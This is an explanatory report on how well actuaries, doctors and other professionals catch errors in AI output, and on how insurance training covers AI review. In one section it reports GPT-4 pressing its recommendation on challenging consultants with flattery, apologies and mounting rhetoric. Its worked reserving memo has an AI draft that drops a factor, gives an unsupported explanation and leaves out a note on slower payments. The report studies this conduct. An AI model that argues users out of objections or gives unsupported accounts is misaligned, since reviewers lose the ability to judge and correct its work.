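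The choice of data can matter a great deal when conditions have changed. In one of Friedland's examples, a car insurer's settlement speed and case estimates had both shifted. The estimate of its unpaid claims was almost 50% higher using payments than using reported claims. For the whole US industry, in a more stable period, the two estimates differed by only 4%.

Even a correct calculation on suitable data can miss by more than the AI did. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) applies the standard method to two datasets whose true outstanding amounts are known. For accident insurance, the method gives 23,064 against a true 24,212, about 5% too low. For liability insurance, it gives 11,526 against 15,730, which is 27% too low and about twice the typical error the method predicts. The researchers trace part of the shortfall to claims that customers had not yet reported.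 A reviewer who finds and restores the missing 1.1 factor makes the memo consistent with its method, but she still has to decide whether the method suits this insurer.

### The review record

Dave Dillon, in the May 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, recommends that firms settle in advance what reviewers must check, who checks it and how they record it. For this memo, half a page is enough:

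| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work reviewed | AI-drafted reserving memo, motor, at 31 December 2025. Prompt, system version and original draft saved with this record. |
| Reviewer | Reserving actuary, 14 January 2026 |
| Checked | Premiums and payments against the ledger: agree. Ultimates for all three years, before reading the memo's. Loss ratios across years. Source of the underwriting explanation. All notes in the data file. |
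| Errors found | 2025 ultimate omits the 24-to-36-month factor of 1.1, so 2,100 should be 2,310 and the reserve of 880 should be 1,090. No evidence for better underwriting. Memo ignores the note on slower payments. |
| Changed | Corrected the 2025 figures. Deleted the underwriting explanation. |
| Accepted without checking | Individual claim files. Assumption that the insurer pays nothing after 36 months. |
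| Open question | Asked the claims department which claims slowed, from when, and for closed-claim counts. If the insurer has paid only 56% of the 2025 total, the reserve is about 1,280. |
| Decision | Memo not signed. Treat 1,090 as provisional until the claims department replies. |

The last three entries are probably the most useful and the easiest to leave out. Without them, a manager reading the record would see that two errors were found and corrected, and might reasonably take 1,090 as the answer. Next quarter's reviewer can also use the saved draft to check whether the system drops the same factor again.

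### Which steps need an actuary

A novice with a good checklist could do a fair amount of this review.

| Step | What it catches in this memo | What a novice could do | What needs domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile inputs | Nothing, since the inputs are right | Match every figure to the ledger | Little, if the ledger is clear |
| Recompute | The missing factor | Apply a written formula | Choosing the factors in real data |
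| Compare loss ratios | The missing factor, indirectly | Spot the fall to 62.5% | Judging whether such a fall is plausible |
| Demand a source | The unsupported explanation | Notice that the memo cites none | Deciding what would count as evidence |
| Read the file for omissions | The payment slowdown | List every note the memo doesn't mention | Seeing that slower payments undermine the method |

Recomputing is easier in this example than at work, because both available years give a factor of exactly 1.5. In Friedland's US figures for reported claims, the first-year factor is 1.168 if the actuary averages the last five years and 1.164 if she averages the last three. Either choice is defensible, and switching between them changes the 2007 estimate of $63 billion by about $200 million. A novice who had learned only one of these averages might report the other as an error. Yulia Nechay and Ben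 Zickel, who proposed the parallel AI estimate discussed earlier, point out that two highly competent actuaries can reach materially different results from the same portfolio. So the checklist would need to include a threshold, set by an actuary, below which the novice should ignore a difference.

The novice would struggle most with the payment note. She could copy it into the record as something the memo doesn't mention, and that alone would be valuable, because an actuary would then see it. But she might just as easily treat it as office news, since an outsider couldn't tell from the words "claim payments slower" that the reserve is affected, let alone in which direction. Slower payments make the claims look cheaper than they are, so correcting for them raises the reserve.

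A better checklist would help, up to a point. Berquist and Sherman drew up questions for actuaries to put to other departments, and Friedland reprints an updated version in which the actuary asks the claims executive directly whether the rate of settlement has changed. A novice could ask that question and pass on the answer. But the list already has 22 questions for the claims executive alone, and it can only cover changes that somebody thought of in advance.

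## Experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors

Researchers could measure how often actuaries catch the missing factor in the reserving memo by giving the memo to a hundred actuaries, with the error in half of the copies, and counting who flags it. Most experiments of this kind test doctors, who grade images or answer clinical questions with help from an AI system that the researchers know is wrong on some cases. The researchers compare the results with the same doctors' work without AI, or with their work when the AI's advice was right.

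### The older evidence on experts

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, and found that experts are prone to automation bias too. According to Okumura's summary, they explained the bias as a problem of attention, in which people doing several tasks check the automated one least and skip more checks as their mental load grows.

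Their review predates language models, but an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 pointed the same way. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

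| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how they would have done without advice. It may also understate a little how often they caught wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose a different wrong grade counts as incorrect.

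### Doctors checking a language model's answers

A more recent experiment used a real language model that made its own mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each took 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

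With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the published counts imply that their accuracy fell from 52% to 34% in the 92 of 736 decisions where CORA gave a wrong answer. On their own, the doctors had been right in 48 of those 92, and they kept the right answer in 31. In the 44 where they had been wrong, they never switched to the correct answer.

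Chanda and colleagues report that doctors who knew the right answer resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). An employer would care more about how often doctors given wrong advice made a wrong decision, which was two times in three. That figure includes the 44 cases where the doctor didn't know the answer. More vigilance would have done little in those cases, because the doctors would have needed to look the answer up and the instructions told them not to consult anything else.

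### Recruiters, lenders and cadets

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of discriminatory AI advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

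The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those who decided without a system favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. Neither system had much influence on any single choice. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. A slight influence in the same direction over many decisions is enough to produce discrimination, and it would be hard to notice when reviewing a single decision.

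In this experiment, warning people about a bias and leaving them free to override it didn't cancel the bias. It doesn't quite test error detection, because the participants already knew about the fault and the discriminatory systems were better at predicting who would do well (about 91% accurate in cross-validation, against about 85%). EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment on hiring at the University of Washington, where people's choices mirrored those of a simulated AI whose recommendations showed severe, moderate or no racial bias.

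The results for military cadets are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, within seven or ten seconds. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

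Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2% and 8.3%. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5%) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

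### Auditors, and the professions nobody tested here

Auditing is the closest to insurance work, but the evidence on auditors is indirect. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used a data test containing a warning sign of fraud. Among those who had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised the matter with their boss or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test from someone else. The test involved no AI error, but an actuary who receives a finished memo is in much the same position as an auditor who inherits a test.

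Other audit research measures trust rather than how many auditors find a planted error. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford have studied how far auditors rely on algorithmic estimates when the algorithm can learn from new data (Gies College of Business, 2025). In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on whether automating part of an audit lowers auditors' motivation and then harms their judgment on a later task, but they report no results.

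None of these experiments used lawyers, claims handlers, underwriters or actuaries, though smaller or in-house experiments with them may exist. The claims experts and actuarially trained people in the insurance benchmarks answered the questions themselves rather than reviewing a model's answers. Any detection rate for an insurer's reviewers is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from medicine.

### Whether expertise protects

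Experience helps professionals catch AI errors, but how much it helps varies widely between experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group, this could be due to chance. The experts also did much better than those in the mammogram experiment, where the most experienced radiologists still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

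*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including some experts, also followed incorrect AI advice, even after the researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

A plausible explanation is that experience protects reviewers when it gives them an answer of their own that they trust more than the machine's. A specialist who has seen thousands of normal blood vessels can recognize a harmless bend at once. The dermatology results partly fit this explanation, since nearly half of CORA's wrong answers went to doctors who hadn't reached the right answer themselves. But knowing the right answer isn't enough, since 17 of the 48 doctors who had it gave it up.

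The West Point result is harder to interpret. Cadets knew more about AI than the public group, and they were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI knowledge, and neither factor predicted who was misled. They suggest that military education and AI training explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI mistakes common knowledge.

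The cadets had both kinds of preparation, so it is hard to tell from their results whether reviewing AI is a separate skill. A cleaner experiment would give the same flawed memos to experienced actuaries who know little about AI and to AI-literate juniors. The comparison would also help an insurer decide whom to hire.

People may also treat an error differently depending on who they think made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that, in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

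### Explanations, citations and false confidence

Many developers add explanations or sources to AI output so that people can check it. Results from medicine suggest that these additions persuade users at least as much as they inform them. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the trials, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more often with the displayed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

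In the dermatology experiment, doctors were much more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought at least one citation supported it. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

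These doctors read each passage and recorded whether it supported the answer, as a careful reviewer of a memo should. In those 23 cases their verdict was mistaken, since no source can truly support a wrong answer. A passage about the right disease and drug looks like support even if it never establishes the point in question. An actuary could make the same mistake with a memo that cites a real claims report as evidence that payments have slowed, when the report covers a different line of business.

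The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have believed the answer first and then found the citation persuasive. Still, Chanda and colleagues mention two other experiments that suggest a similar effect. In one, citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. In the other, heat maps on medical images made radiologists defer more quickly to diagnoses, whether right or wrong.

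AI can also make reviewers more confident without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed the grade for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An employer who asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore partly be measuring the AI's influence on them.

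In a Wharton business school study reported in gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, people followed wrong AI answers 79.8% of the time on general questions not drawn from any profession. Their accuracy was 45.8% without AI and 31.5% when the AI was wrong, and using AI made them more confident. However, participants chose whether to consult the AI, so they may have done so mostly when they had no idea of the answer.

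### Time pressure and volume

Workload deserves more direct study than it has received. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people verify less under load, but they based this on older research on automation. Among the newer experiments, neither Chanda's nor the Joint Research Centre's varied workload between groups. Chanda's doctors all answered 16 questions, and the Centre's professionals all chose from 12 pairs. Kahn and colleagues set time limits of seven and ten seconds, but their main figures don't separate the two, and they left out the hardest trials because nobody could have verified the advice in them.

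The dermatology session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or one to two minutes per question, including time to read the citations. Since doctors with more than a minute per question reached the right answer on a third of those the system got wrong, the 1.2-second reviews that ProPublica reported at Cigna are unlikely to catch many errors.

Volume probably also matters because the tool is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier paper about recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that a high-quality system gives people a reason to stop paying attention, and that a firm might sometimes get better results from people working with a worse system. An insurer that upgrades its tool could reasonably expect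 its reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors, even if their workload stays the same.

### Arguing with a chatbot

A reviewer who doubts an answer can also ask the chatbot to defend it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and the model's replies to questions and objections.

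When consultants challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 usually kept to it and argued more intensely the harder they pushed. It first added more supporting figures. If the consultant pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. It then used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness. In one reply, it politely blamed the consultant for not having provided the financial data.

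It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether this talks reviewers out of correct objections, because Walsh doesn't say how many consultants dropped one. Downes, a writer on education technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Walsh puts the number of participants at 72, but Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the output.

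Newer models sometimes change their answers when challenged, as Ian Schnoor's exchange about the spreadsheet links showed. If a model accepts every objection or rejects every one, its replies don't help the reviewer judge whether she was right. To measure the harm properly, researchers would have to give participants drafts with known errors, let half the participants question the chatbot, and count the correct objections that were withdrawn. The researchers would also need to count the mistaken objections that were withdrawn, since talking a reviewer out of a false alarm is useful.

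### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers also overrule AI systems that are right, and the harm from this can outweigh the benefit of the errors they catch. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The trials of doctors and language models that *AI Consilium* reviews are mostly consistent with this finding. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 did well by itself on diagnosis, but doctors with access to it did not do significantly better than doctors with ordinary resources. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors using GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than doctors without it, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors working with AI were again not clearly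 better than the AI alone.

In the dermatology study, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the doctors using it were right in 608. The doctors gave the right answer in 31 decisions that CORA got wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 that it got right, usually because they stuck to their own answer. As reviewers, they had a detection rate of at least 34% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

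The problem gets worse as the system improves. Suppose a better version is wrong on only 20 questions in 1,000 and the doctors keep the same two rates. They would correct about 7 wrong answers and change about 102 right answers to wrong ones. Doctor and system together would be right 88.5% of the time, against 98% for the system alone. Doctors would presumably learn to trust the better version more, which would reduce false alarms but probably also the detection rate.

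Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would also have earned significantly more by following either system every time. The participants earned no more with AI than without it, and the researchers describe the result as aversion to algorithms more than automation bias. In interviews, some participants said they could judge a candidate's specific situation better than a system could. They also asked for feedback on whether the AI's advice had been right and for guidance on when to override it, neither of which the experiment had given them.

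Experienced auditors may resist AI-supported advice because it threatens their sense of who they are as professionals, according to researchers who ran two experiments with auditors (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). The researchers had some of the auditors write about their strongest professional skills, to see whether this made them more open to such advice (Gies College of Business, 2026). A threat to professional identity could explain why auditors under-use the advice, but it doesn't show that those in the experiments would have done better by agreeing with it more.

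Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure probably shouldn't be quoted. The number of trials behind it is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed, and didn't change anything.

These experiments also make wrongful rejection look worse than it is in office work. A doctor who rejected CORA's answer had to commit to her own on the spot, but an actuary who doubts a reserve can phone the claims department. If the memo turns out to be right, she has lost an hour, whereas missing a real error could cost millions. An insurer should therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as reviewers still have time for their other work.

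### How the experiments differ from daily work

Errors are far more common in most experiments than in a working system. The advice was wrong about half the time for the cadets and in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. A high error rate lets researchers collect enough mistakes in an afternoon, but it may change how people judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists who read a set of images with more cancers than usual may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling something abnormal. Reviewers who meet an AI mistake every few minutes could likewise become more suspicious than they would be at work, and so catch a larger share of the mistakes.

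*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with a more realistic error rate: the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, about one for every ten AI errors. That is much better than the mammogram result, and it suggests that alarming figures from experiments with planted errors don't always apply to errors an AI makes on its own. Perhaps pathologists found the model's natural mistakes easier to spot than planted ones. But even with more than 5,000 readings, an estimate based on 12 events is rough, and a smaller company would need years to collect as many.

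Participants also know that they are in a study. The dermatologists' invitation described an evaluation of an AI tool and didn't mention that some answers would be wrong, but they had to rate every citation before continuing, which few doctors do on a normal day. The stakes were also low, since the recruiters and lenders earned about six euros or less and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. Professional liability might make people more careful, or more willing to follow a system that their employer has approved.

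These experiments probably differ most from insurers' work in the form of the task. An aircraft silhouette, a mammogram or a multiple-choice question has one answer and takes seconds or minutes. None of the experiments asked anyone to read a long report, trace its figures through a workbook and decide whether something was missing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' experiment measured only errors of commission, because participants could not correct their answer when no advice arrived. Yet AI models often omit things when they work on long insurance files. An actuary reviewing the reserving memo would have to notice, without any prompt, that it never mentions the slower payments.

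## What is being taught in insurance and other professions

Someone can quickly learn what an AI fabrication is and still sign a reserving memo without noticing that a factor is missing. The most important features of a course are therefore whether learners have to find mistakes in AI-generated work and whether they can fail for missing them. Most of the courses described here instead teach how AI works, where firms use it, and which ethical and legal problems it raises. Some list checking AI output as an aim, but their outlines rarely include an exercise in it. Teachers may do more in class than an outline lists, so the form of assessment is better evidence, because it limits what learners can have demonstrated by the end of the course.

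### The Institutes' AI designation

The Institutes, an American not-for-profit that trains insurance staff, offers the Associate in Insurance AI (AIAI) credential. The Institutes says it consists of three online courses and an ethics requirement. In *Everything You Need to Know about The Institutes’ Associate in Insurance AI* (2026), an interview in the affiliated magazine Risk & Insurance, Adam Carmichael of The Institutes Knowledge Group recommends it to both people early in their careers and experienced leaders. Learners study alone, in segments of five to ten minutes. Most spend a few hours a week on a course for four to six weeks.

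The Institutes' *AIAI 301* introduces AI concepts, data, ethics and prompt writing. *AIAI 302* covers claims, underwriting and marketing, and *AIAI 303* covers leading a team or company that is adopting AI. The assignments for the three courses total 430 minutes, including 35 minutes on claims, 25 on the ethical use of AI and 40 on managing an organization's AI risks.

None of the 15 assignments is explicitly about checking output. The Institutes' *Free AIAI Sample Course* promises that learners will be able to "thoughtfully evaluate and interpret AI outputs", and some assignments probably touch on this. But most of the evaluation in the course outlines is of tools, with learners expected to judge whether an AI product is feasible, reliable and appropriate for insurance. A manager needs that skill to choose a claims system, but a handler reviewing a single settlement letter needs a different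 one. Carmichael also stresses that people should know when not to use AI, which is directly relevant to output review because a reviewer's first step is to ask whether the task suited the tool.

Each course ends with a timed online exam of 50 questions in 65 minutes, or 78 seconds a question, which suggests multiple choice or something equally brief. Brief questions can test a little checking. For example, an examiner could give claims paid of 1,400, growth factors of 1.5 and 1.1 and an AI estimate of 2,100, and ask what went wrong. Many candidates would see in time that the estimate omits the factor of 1.1. But they would know from the question that there is an error and which three numbers to look at, which the reviewer of a real memo isn't told.

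This format is even less suited to testing for omissions. The case files in the actuarial benchmark by Chen and colleagues averaged perhaps 40,000 words. A candidate reading 250 words a minute would need 160 minutes to read one, but the whole exam lasts 65 minutes.

The Institutes reports that students who complete its simulated exam pass the real one at higher rates. Motivated students are probably more likely to do both, so the comparison is weak evidence that the simulated exam helps. Pass rates also don't measure how well anyone reviews AI output.

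### The CII and the "AI fluency gap"

In June 2026, the Chartered Insurance Institute (CII), the British professional body for insurance and personal finance, discussed AI governance with insurance firms, technologists, academics and other professional bodies. Its report on the discussion, *Responsible AI: from policy to practice*, came out in August. According to Walker's (2026) summary, *CCI Issues Warning on AI Fluency Gap*, the CII fears that firms will adopt AI faster than their staff learn to understand, challenge and govern it. It wants boards, risk functions and customer-facing staff to have practical training that goes beyond operating a tool and builds critical thinking, professional scepticism and the confidence to question its output.

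The CII also warns firms that a human in the loop is not a safeguard in itself, and that the person has to be active, informed and accountable. This is a sensible minimum. By ProPublica's account, the review of Cigna's PxDx denials would have failed it, because doctors who never opened the files were not informed. But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still miss errors. The doctors who tested CORA, the medical question-answering system, had to check every passage it cited, and some still changed a right answer to its wrong one. So an employer would also want to know whether the person can detect the errors that matter. Confidence alone doesn't show that, since a more suspicious reviewer also raises more false alarms.

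It is too early to say whether or how the CII's own courses will address this. Insurance Times reports that the CII has committed to supporting AI policy frameworks, continuing professional development (CPD), benchmarking, regularly updated playbooks, and "maturity models", which grade how advanced a firm's practices are. Those commitments do not include an examined unit on reviewing AI output. In October 2026 the CII released a "CPD Lite Bite" on AI for its members.

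In February 2026 the CII offered a one-day online class in AI for 12 to 16 people, at £209 for members and £269 for others. The first part covered key concepts, the history of AI, machine learning, and systems that process language and images. The second covered the market for AI services, strategy, ethics, and planning tools such as an "AI Heatmap". The class counts towards CPD, which usually records hours spent rather than performance. It came six months before the report, so it can't fairly be read as the CII's response to its own warning. A class of that size would suit a review exercise, since a trainer could go through 12 marked-up drafts in an afternoon.

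The CII had asked for a national skills strategy even earlier. CII (2025) told a parliamentary committee that professionals should be ready to take accountability for what AI produces, and that all of them should learn what harm badly managed AI can do. The 2026 report goes further by calling for people to be able to challenge the output, which is harder to examine than responsibility or awareness.

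### The apprenticeship for senior insurance professionals

England has a much longer programme, an apprenticeship for senior insurance professionals such as claims managers, senior underwriters and loss assessors. It is at Level 6, the same level as a bachelor's degree. Skills England, the government body for vocational training, revised it in 2026, and the new version applies to apprentices who start on or after 14 May (*Senior insurance professional*). An earlier draft, *L6*, put the typical length at 36 months. Aviva, Allianz, Zurich and the CII were among the organizations that helped to write the standard.

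The Skills England standard lists what an apprentice must know, what they must be able to do and how they must behave. Generative AI appears once, in item K15, in a long list of digital tools that also includes telematics and online placement. Apprentices learn to use these tools safely and in line with cyber security procedures. Item S12 requires them to "quality assure the work of colleagues" and give feedback, but no item covers checking what an AI system produced.

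An apprentice could therefore learn not to paste a customer's medical records into a chatbot, and how to check a junior's claim report, without being asked to check one written by a chatbot. Perhaps the people who wrote the standard assumed that learning to check a junior's work would be enough. Much of that skill would carry over, because she still has to compare the report with the policy, but she can't question a chatbot as she would a junior.

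The *ST0520 Level 6 senior insurance professional Assessment Plan* separates the two skills further. It groups K15 with the use of digital tools and cyber security, under an outcome about digital tools, data and security. Checking colleagues' work comes under stakeholder engagement, alongside negotiation and communication. An assessor who follows these headings would have no particular reason to assess AI and checking together.

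The form of assessment is much more promising than the list. Every apprentice submits a portfolio of evidence, and the assessment organization can add a professional discussion, a question-and-answer session, a presentation or a case study. To pass, apprentices must critically analyse and evaluate complex insurance information and use it to make decisions. An assessor could ask them to do this with an AI draft without Skills England having to change the standard.

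Suppose the case study is an AI-written opinion on a burst pipe. It quotes last year's policy limit and omits an endorsement that excludes buildings left empty for more than 30 days. The apprentice gets the policy, the claim form and an hour to mark what is wrong. In the discussion afterwards, the assessor asks how she decided that the parts she accepted were right. Her marks on the page would be the same whether she corrected the limit because it looked low or because she compared it with the current schedule, but her answers in the discussion would be quite different.

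A portfolio alone isn't enough to assess how well an apprentice reviews AI drafts. She might include drafts she corrected, with her notes, and these would be good evidence of skill, but she can't include the errors she missed because she doesn't know about them.

The revised apprenticeships already reach a fair number of people. The claims company Davies had enrolled, or was enrolling, about 60 apprentices on the related Level 4 programme and 15 on the new Level 6 one. Insurance Times reports that more than half of the early-career apprentices due to join Zurich UK in 2026 would follow one of the revised standards. If assessors adopted a case study of this kind, it would reach more trainees each year than a workshop for 16.

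### What employers provide

Most actuaries learn about AI largely by themselves. In summer 2025 the Society of Actuaries (SOA), whose members work mainly in North America, asked members how their employers supported learning about AI and machine learning, and 518 replied to the survey. Alaimo (2025), in *SOA Member AI Survey*, gives these figures, and respondents could choose more than one answer:

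| Employer's support | Up to 10 years' experience | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages staff to teach themselves | 69.3% | 61.0% |
| Gives access to industry resources | 38.7% | 28.5% |
| Runs formal training | 28.0% | 27.2% |
| No formal support | 29.3% | 32.0% |

The sample is skewed, with more than half of respondents having over 20 years' experience and 85% working in North America. Only 4% named general insurance or property and casualty as their field, the one the motor reserving memo belongs to. The percentages for less experienced actuaries imply a group of about 75 people, so the 28% with formal training would be 21 people. The survey is also over a year old, and the field has changed a good deal since. Its questions covered learning AI in general, so "formal training" may have meant a course on writing prompts.

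Some respondents said their employers provided lunchtime talks, subscriptions to an online data course or "AI champions" among the staff, while others said their employer blocked or discouraged AI. About half of the more experienced actuaries who used AI called skill gaps a barrier to wider use in their organization, compared with 38% of the less experienced. Among respondents who added their own barriers, the most common concern was inaccurate or invented output, and many found that the work of checking it outweighed the benefit of using the tool. This is a good reason to train people to check output efficiently.

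Outside firms are selling courses too. Insurance Times' *New AI apprenticeship for insurance industry launched* reports that Wiser Academy, a training company, launched a programme to help insurance firms go beyond ad hoc use of AI and create AI champions within departments. Champions are an easy way to spread a habit through a department. But if a champion shows colleagues how to produce a claim summary in 30 seconds and not how to check it against the file, they will pick up the habit of producing summaries without checking them.

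Self-teaching works reasonably well for learning to use a tool, because a bad prompt gives a visibly bad result and the learner can try again. It works poorly for learning to review, because an actuary who misses an error in an AI draft usually isn't told, and she may take the lack of feedback as proof that she checked well. Some professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for this kind of feedback. An employer can provide it only if someone knows the right answers, so an expert has to recheck a sample of the reviewed drafts or someone has to plant errors in drafts before review.

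### What the SOA's panel wants junior actuaries to learn

The most specific ideas about teaching review come from experienced actuaries and mainly concern mentoring. In *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era* (Poon Affat, 2026), a panel from universities, insurers, reinsurers, brokers and consultancies discusses how juniors should learn judgment when they can get a polished answer from an AI system. The panel's ideas are opinions unsupported by measurements, and the SOA doesn't adopt them as its position, but they are closer to actuaries' actual work than most course outlines.

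One panellist worries that students can produce answers that may well be right without doing the thinking needed to defend them. Another says that some practising actuaries already run data through models without understanding what they are doing, so the problem is older than generative AI. One participant says "the Excel actuary kind of needs to come back", and the proposed remedy is to give newcomers "time and breathing room" to work through problems by hand.

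The panel also warns against preserving skills that nobody needs. Actuarial exams tested commutation functions long after computers had made them impractical. These tables of ready-made values let life actuaries price policies with pencil and paper. Panellists compare teaching such methods with teaching the slide rule.

These two pieces of advice are in tension, and the panel doesn't say which manual methods to keep. A workable rule might be to keep a method if a reviewer would use it to check the machine's output. By that rule, commutation functions can be dropped, since hardly anyone would check a modern valuation with them. Running chain-ladder by hand on a few accident years should stay, because that is how the reviewer found the missing 1.1.

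The panellist who worries about polished answers also remembers a senior actuary who could look at any model's output and find where the model failed. The panel wants juniors to learn to do this by testing extreme cases and looking for the conditions under which a result fails. For example, a mentor could ask a trainee what chain-ladder predicts for a new accident year in which the insurer has paid nothing in the first 12 months. The method multiplies payments by factors, and 0 × 1.5 × 1.1 is 0, so it predicts that those accidents will never cost anything. That is absurd, because people were injured even if the insurer hasn't paid them yet. A trainee who works this out has understood that slow payments can make the method's estimate too low, and would have a good chance of seeing why the memo's missing note about slower payments matters.

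The panel also wants juniors to treat a model's output as an input to a decision and to be able to override that output. In the reserving example, a junior who treats the corrected reserve this way still phones the claims department after the arithmetic agrees.

Peer review gets similar emphasis. An actuary should produce work that another actuary, friendly or not, can examine in detail, and she can't answer a challenge by saying that she relied on the AI. Another exercise that would be easy to run is to have a trainee correct an AI draft and then defend it before a colleague whose job is to challenge it. The trainee would soon discover which figures she had accepted without knowing where they came from.

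One panellist who has taught data science calls language models "a very good productivity tool, but a very bad teaching tool". Experts can use them to work faster because they know roughly what the answer should look like. A beginner who asks for the answer skips the step that would have taught her what to expect. The panel allows beginners to use these models for exploration, as long as it doesn't replace learning the underlying method.

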